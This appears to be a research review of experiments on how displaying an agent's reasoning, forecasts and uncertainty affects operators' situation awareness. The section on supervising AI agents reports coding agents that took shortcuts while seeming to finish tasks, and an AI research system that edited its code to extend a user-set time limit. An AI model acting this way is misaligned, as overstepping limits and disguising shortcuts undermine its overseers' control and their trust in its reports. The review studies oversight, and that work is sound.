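Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen (2017), in *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member*, had 60 people watch the robot while also looking for threats in a virtual environment. Each person used four displays:

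- The first showed the robot's state, surroundings and current goal.
- The second added the main motive behind its actions, such as saving time.
- The third added forecasts, including its expected use of resources and its arrival time.
- The fourth also marked information the robot was unsure about, with auras around the icons.

The Army group's 2018 review, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, reports the answers to the SAGAT-style questions by level. Perception did not differ significantly between the displays. Comprehension was better with the third display than with the second, and projection was better with the third than with either of the first two. Adding uncertainty markings did not improve scores further. These effects were modest, with the display accounting for about 6 per cent of the variation in comprehension scores.

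Comprehension improved at the third display, which is odd because the second already showed the robot's motive. Perhaps a forecast makes a motive easier to understand. An operator who sees the robot cross rough ground to save time may wonder whether that makes sense until a forecast shows that the robot will arrive early. The experiment did not test this explanation.

Comprehension and projection rose together here, unlike in the RoboLeader comparison, but the questions were about different things. The Squad Member questions were about the robot, and the third display showed the robot's own forecasts. RoboLeader's SA3 questions were about the safety of a road, and the screen showed no forecast of that. People may well get better at predicting a robot that displays its predictions without getting better at predicting the world around it, and they may even get worse at that.

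Van de Merwe and colleagues report little evidence that transparency affected how accurately people detected targets while they monitored the Squad Member. Accuracy might have fallen if the extra information had drawn attention away from the surroundings.

Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues (2016), in *Agent Transparency And The Autonomous Squad Member*, had already reported that people maintained awareness best when they saw the robot's forecasts along with its plans and reasons. Both papers describe the same robot and four displays based on the same model, so it is safer to treat them as one finding than to count one as a replication of the other.

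### A display with forecasts but no questions about the future

The first Squad Member experiment found much less. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) divided 45 students into three equal groups. The students watched a vehicle icon follow a set path through six scenarios. The first group saw only the current condition of four resources, such as the battery. The second also saw regions that would help or hinder the vehicle, and the third saw those regions plus forecasts of the vehicle's resources and signs of uncertainty.

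Participants answered eight questions, 18 times each. The experimenters scored each answer by the proportion of correct choices. These are the averages for half of the questions:

| Question | Current condition only | Helpful and hazardous regions added | Forecasts and uncertainty also added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which resources are green now? | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Which resources fell most recently? | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
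| What hazard did the robot last cross? | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Why did the resources fall? | 0.31 | 0.86 | 0.79 |

The large improvements in the bottom two rows are not evidence of better thinking, because the first group's display did not show hazards and the right answer for them was "I don't know". Boyce and colleagues thought it unfair to count these questions against the first group and left them out when comparing all three groups. On the four remaining questions, the groups averaged 78, 78 and 76 per cent. An overall test was significant (p = .014), but no comparison between two groups on a single question was.

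Adding the forecasts made no detectable difference between the second and third groups (p = .978), but none of the eight questions asked what would happen next. The experiment could have missed even a large improvement in projection, so it does not contradict the later result. The report's labels "SA 1" to "SA 8" are question numbers, not levels of awareness.

The forecasts may have done some harm. The third group was worse than the second at remembering which resources had just fallen, by about three standard errors. Boyce and colleagues excluded this question from their comparison of those two groups because the scores were much more spread out in one group than in the other. The third group's display had a second set of resource icons for the forecast amounts, which people may have confused with the first. However, this was one question out of eight, and the two groups were within seven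 percentage points of each other on each of the others.

The project's third and last experiment introduced a robot that sometimes made mistakes. The U.S. Army's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019) reports that participants who saw an error kept rating the robot as less reliable even when it made no more errors. Displaying the robot's underlying logic didn't change this. These ratings were a kind of projection, since participants were judging how the robot would behave in future, but a reliability rating is harder to score as right or wrong than a predicted arrival time. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe a Squad Member experiment that similarly added in-depth reasons and found no improvement in awareness.

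### Ships' navigators in heavy traffic

Most of this research used students or members of the public, but van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues tested 34 nautical navigators in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* (2024). The navigators interpreted information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings in 16 traffic situations of varying complexity. The display's four levels of transparency differed in what they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

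Navigators' awareness improved with more transparent displays, and their workload did not rise. Complex traffic reduced awareness overall, but transparency cancelled out this effect at Level 2, so navigators with the more transparent displays still understood the agent's reasoning.

To illustrate such a result with invented figures, suppose navigators answer 80 per cent of comprehension questions correctly in simple traffic, whether or not the screen explains the system's planned turn. In complex traffic, their score might fall to 60 per cent if the screen shows only the turn, but stay at 80 per cent if it also shows which ships the system is avoiding and why. A study that tested only simple traffic would have found no benefit from showing the reasoning.

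Van de Merwe and colleagues report that added information protected comprehension from the effects of a difficult situation, but not perception or projection. This is the closest parallel to the RoboLeader split in any of these experiments, though a loose one, because the added information did not lower projection.

The navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions and planned actions when the display included the extra reasoning. This delay matters far more when the other ship is two minutes away than when it is half an hour away, and the researchers advised caution in time-critical uses.

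More preparation also went into these displays than into most. According to the doctoral thesis *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, it included observations and interviews with 11 navigators to establish what they need to know. Five navigators then helped develop the interface in workshops. The result is therefore encouraging for careful designers, but it is a poor guide to what happens when someone simply adds reasons to an existing screen.

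Complex traffic and RoboLeader's fuller map both increased information load but had opposite effects on comprehension. This is probably because each additional ship gave operators another problem to solve, while the hazards shown on RoboLeader's alternative road were facts they needed for a choice they already had to make. Counting icons to measure load would not capture this difference.

### Nuclear control rooms

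*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2021) reports three simulator experiments with licensed nuclear operators. In the first two, the transparent displays covered automation of individual parts of the plant, such as controllers and safety interlocks. In the third, an agent ran procedures across the whole plant during a cold start-up, and operators could follow its activities on two dedicated displays.

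None of the experiments produced separate scores for perception, comprehension and projection. Van de Merwe and colleagues summarise the overall results as follows:

| Experiment | Added information | Awareness | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the automatic components were doing | No change in self-ratings | Better |
| 2 | What they were doing, plus what had failed and why | Higher self-ratings | Better |
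| 3 | The agent's past and current activities, on separate displays | No change on a test called the Process Overview Measure | No better, and worse at noticing deviations |

Operators in the second experiment felt better informed when spoken messages included a diagnosis as well as a description of what the automation had done. The diagnosis may have improved their comprehension by connecting an event with its cause, or it may only have made them feel more confident. Self-ratings cannot distinguish between the two.

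In the third experiment, operators with the dedicated displays noticed fewer deviations in the plant and made fewer checks of their own. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that people struggled to monitor the plant and the agent at once, and that the separate displays may have drawn their attention. In the earlier experiments, some of the added information appeared beside the component it described, so operators could look at both together.

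This is plausible, and it fits the naval experiment in which a panel that logged changes made people miss more of them once they had other work to do. But the third nuclear experiment also used a different kind of automation, with one agent in charge of the plant instead of many small automatic functions. The disappointing result could come from the agent, the placement of its displays or both. Showing the same agent's activities on the operators' main displays could separate the two effects.

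### Is it the amount of information or the kind?

In every experiment in the 2022 review, each display added information to the one before. This is practical, but it means the display with forecasts also has the most information. If awareness improves, experimenters can't tell whether the forecasts would have worked without the reasons beneath them, and if it gets worse, they can't tell whether the forecasts were unhelpful or there was too much to read.

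Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload*, came closer to separating the two by running one experiment on each. In both experiments, one agent recommended unmanned vehicles for missions, and the other kept a vessel on its path and needed an operator to notice abnormal readings.

In the first experiment, 12 undergraduates worked with either one agent at a time or two at once, with the same total number of tasks. Working with two at once reduced the average SART score from 25.0 to 16.6 and raised the workload rating from 39.8 to 48.3. SART was lower when the two agents were of different kinds (15.1) than when they were of the same kind (18.2). The kind of agent made no significant difference when students worked with one at a time.

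In the second experiment, 22 undergraduates used either basic displays or displays that included reasoning. This time the displays with reasoning raised SART scores from 17.5 to 22.6, lowered workload and improved accuracy from about 75 to 82 per cent.

More information was therefore harmful when it came from two jobs competing for attention and helpful when it explained one job. The reasoning on the transparent display included finished calculations, which helps explain the second result. Students with the basic display knew the formulas for comparing two vehicles but did not see them worked out, so the transparent display left students less to do even though it showed more information.

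The first result is weaker evidence about awareness. SART scores fall as demand rises, so doing two jobs at once could lower them without reducing anyone's understanding of either job. Xu and colleagues report only total scores, which don't separate demand from understanding, and their sample of 12 people is small.

A cleaner test would keep the number of items constant. In the convoy task, one group would see hazards on both roads, while another would see hazards on one road and, in place of the other road's hazards, the same number of icons in a distant province. If both groups did worse at projection than people with a sparse map, the amount of information would be the cause. If only the second group did worse, relevance would matter more.

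Knowing more doesn't always help, either. *Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human-Robot Teams* (2025), from the Australian research agency CSIRO, describes a framework in which awareness can fall out of line with what people need to know by being late, lost, inaccurate, incomplete or "excess". The consequences it lists include unnecessary mental load and fatigue. Ordinary probes miss excess awareness because they test whether an operator knows something, not whether knowing it was worth the effort.

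### Information about doubt

In several of these experiments, telling operators how uncertain or old the information was did not reliably help. The Squad Member's uncertainty markings did not improve awareness, and showing the age of RoboLeader's reports had mixed effects. Bhaskara interpreted the Squad Member result as a sign that too much transparency may overwhelm people. The result is weak support for that interpretation, because people may have ignored the markings, or the questions may not have required them.

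*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports an experiment on how people use such information, which measured their decisions but not their awareness. In 200 short missions, 131 students chose between two unmanned vehicles with help from an agent that was right 75 per cent of the time. On half of the missions, they saw how the agent had made its calculations and what effect it expected from factors such as rain. For some students, the agent also marked each recommendation as "somewhat" or "highly" confident.

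Students made faster and more accurate decisions with the more transparent display. Those who saw the confidence labels used them, but did no better overall than those who did not see them. When the labels showed low confidence, these students rejected more of the agent's advice, both good and bad, without getting better at finding its mistakes.

To find a mistake, an operator needs to know what the agent is unsure about. If the agent reports that it is "somewhat confident in the eastern road", the operator has a reason to hesitate, but the message mainly changes how far they rely on the agent. Reading that "the report of mines on the eastern road may be out of date" gives them something to check, which could improve their comprehension and projection.

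Even informative displays don't guarantee this kind of checking. The same paper describes earlier experiments in which transparency mostly helped people accept good advice and had less effect on whether they rejected bad advice. In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, transparency increased automation bias. People who find an agent's reason convincing may stop checking, which helps them accept correct advice but not catch the agent's errors.

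### Explanations in a fast game

In *Comparing Levels and Types of Situational-Awareness based Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2022), Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey recruited 180 people online to defend cities from missiles. An aiming agent helped in some sessions, and 20 per cent of its decisions were wrong. The researchers designed six visual explanations, two for each level of the SAT model, and showed each to a different group of 30 people.

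The labels "SA1", "SA2" and "SA3" describe the level of awareness each explanation was meant to support, not what participants knew. The only measure of awareness was the short SART questionnaire, which produced one combined score per session. Without the aiming agent, the six groups' average scores ranged from 75 to 82. The differences between groups were not significant without the agent (p = .26) or with it (p = .08).

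The explanations did affect performance. Lines showing the order in which the agent planned to aim were meant to support Level 3. In sessions without the aiming agent, people with these lines hit 59 per cent of the threatening missiles, 9 percentage points fewer than they had hit without any help. People whose display highlighted targets by priority hit 74 per cent, 7 points more than they had unaided.

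The apparent evidence that forecasts are distracting depends on how the researchers sorted the displays. One of their Level 2 explanations drew each missile's path and where it was heading. This was arguably a useful forecast, since it raised the proportion of shots that hit real threats by 5 points. Counting it as Level 3 would have made the conclusion about forecasts more favourable. It might be better to distinguish forecasts of the missiles, which people needed to aim, from forecasts of the agent's next move, which they did not need when they were aiming for themselves.

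Daronnat and colleagues' game also left almost no time to study an explanation. At the harder setting, three missiles appeared every four seconds, or about 1.3 seconds per missile. At that pace, even a clear explanation is no use if it takes two seconds to read.

### People who supervise AI agents

Users of AI agents that write code or analyse data are in a similar position to a convoy operator, except that the agent may take hundreds of steps and the user often looks at them only afterwards. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) studied this work in a computational biology laboratory, where a team gives research tasks to coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, and then examines the outputs, logs and failures.

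This was fieldwork, not a controlled experiment. It has no scores for perception, comprehension or projection, but it suggests where awareness is likely to fail. In some cases, an agent appeared to have completed a task, but closer review showed that it had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. The reviewers could see the finished result, so the main difficulty was comprehension rather than perception. They had to judge whether the steps behind the result were scientifically acceptable.

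An incident that Passi and Singh describe could be turned into a test of all three levels. During trials of the AI Scientist, a system built by the company Sakana AI to automate research, experiments ran over their time limit. Instead of making them faster, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit. An experimenter could show people a log of such a run and ask:

1. Which file did the agent change?
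2. Did that change respect the limit the user had set?
3. If the user starts ten more runs with the edited code, what will happen to the computing budget?

The experimenter could then vary the log's length, or add the agent's own summary, and see which answers changed. If the summary described the edit as a routine fix, it might improve the first answer but worsen the second.

Passi and Singh recommend selective transparency, with cues suited to the task and the user, because people need enough clarity to avoid being overwhelmed by complex records. The operator experiments support this general advice but are a less certain guide to the details, because a message about one of two roads is much simpler than a record of an agent's work across many files.

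### Why the results differ

The results probably differ mainly because the questions were about different things. Gains in the Squad Member and navigator experiments were partly or wholly in people's understanding of the agent. The RoboLeader questions were about the operator's surroundings, the route and its safety. Information about an agent should help people answer questions about that agent, particularly if the answer is on the screen, but there is less reason to expect it to help with questions about other things.

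The operator's job matters too. Someone who controls a plant has less attention to spare for an agent's reasons than someone who only watches a robot. The dissertation *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* found in simulations that the effects of transparency and explanations depended on interdependence, or how far the person and the agent relied on each other. Experimenters who vary the display but not the job would miss this dependence.

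Expertise may partly explain the navigators' good results, since they could relate the system's reasoning to years of experience at sea. Twelve of the 17 experiments in the 2022 review used people who were not experts in the task. But expertise isn't enough by itself, because the licensed operators in the third nuclear experiment gained nothing from their extra displays. It may help mainly when experts already know how to use the kind of information being added. RoboLeader's participants were at a particular disadvantage because they did not know how quickly a report of a sniper goes out of date.

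Time pressure could explain some of the conflicting results, such as why detailed plans hurt performance in the missile game. The navigators' slower responses also suggest that reasoning would be less welcome in an emergency. But time pressure is a poor explanation for participants' low projection scores with RoboLeader, because the simulation paused while they chose a route.

The design of the display may matter as much as its content. The Squad Member used icons its designers had tested with users, whereas RoboLeader sent text. Daronnat and colleagues cite a 1991 study in which people responded to icons in about a third of the time they needed for letters and numbers. Reading nine short items of text is a different task from glancing at three icons, even if both contain the same facts.

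The table lists the main experiments and marks those that reported awareness only as a combined score, which cannot be used to test the RoboLeader pattern.

| Experiment | Participants | What changed | Awareness | Combined score only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selkowitz and colleagues, 2017 | 60 people | Robot's motive, forecasts and uncertainty | Perception unchanged; comprehension and projection higher with forecasts | No |
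| Boyce and colleagues | 45 students | Regions on the map, then forecasts and uncertainty | Little change on shared questions; none about the future | No, but not grouped by level |
| Van de Merwe and colleagues, 2024 | 34 navigators | System's reasoning and inputs; traffic complexity | Higher with transparency; comprehension protected in complex traffic | No |
| Skraaning and Jamieson, experiments 1 and 2 | Licensed nuclear crews | Activity of automatic components, with diagnosis in the second | Unchanged in the first, higher in the second | Yes |
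| Skraaning and Jamieson, experiment 3 | Licensed nuclear crews | Separate displays for a plant-wide agent | Unchanged | Yes |
| Daronnat and colleagues | 180 people online | Six visual explanations | No significant difference | Yes |
| Xu and colleagues, experiment 1 | 12 students | Two agents at once instead of one | Lower | Yes |
| Xu and colleagues, experiment 2 | 22 students | Agents' reasoning | Higher | Yes |
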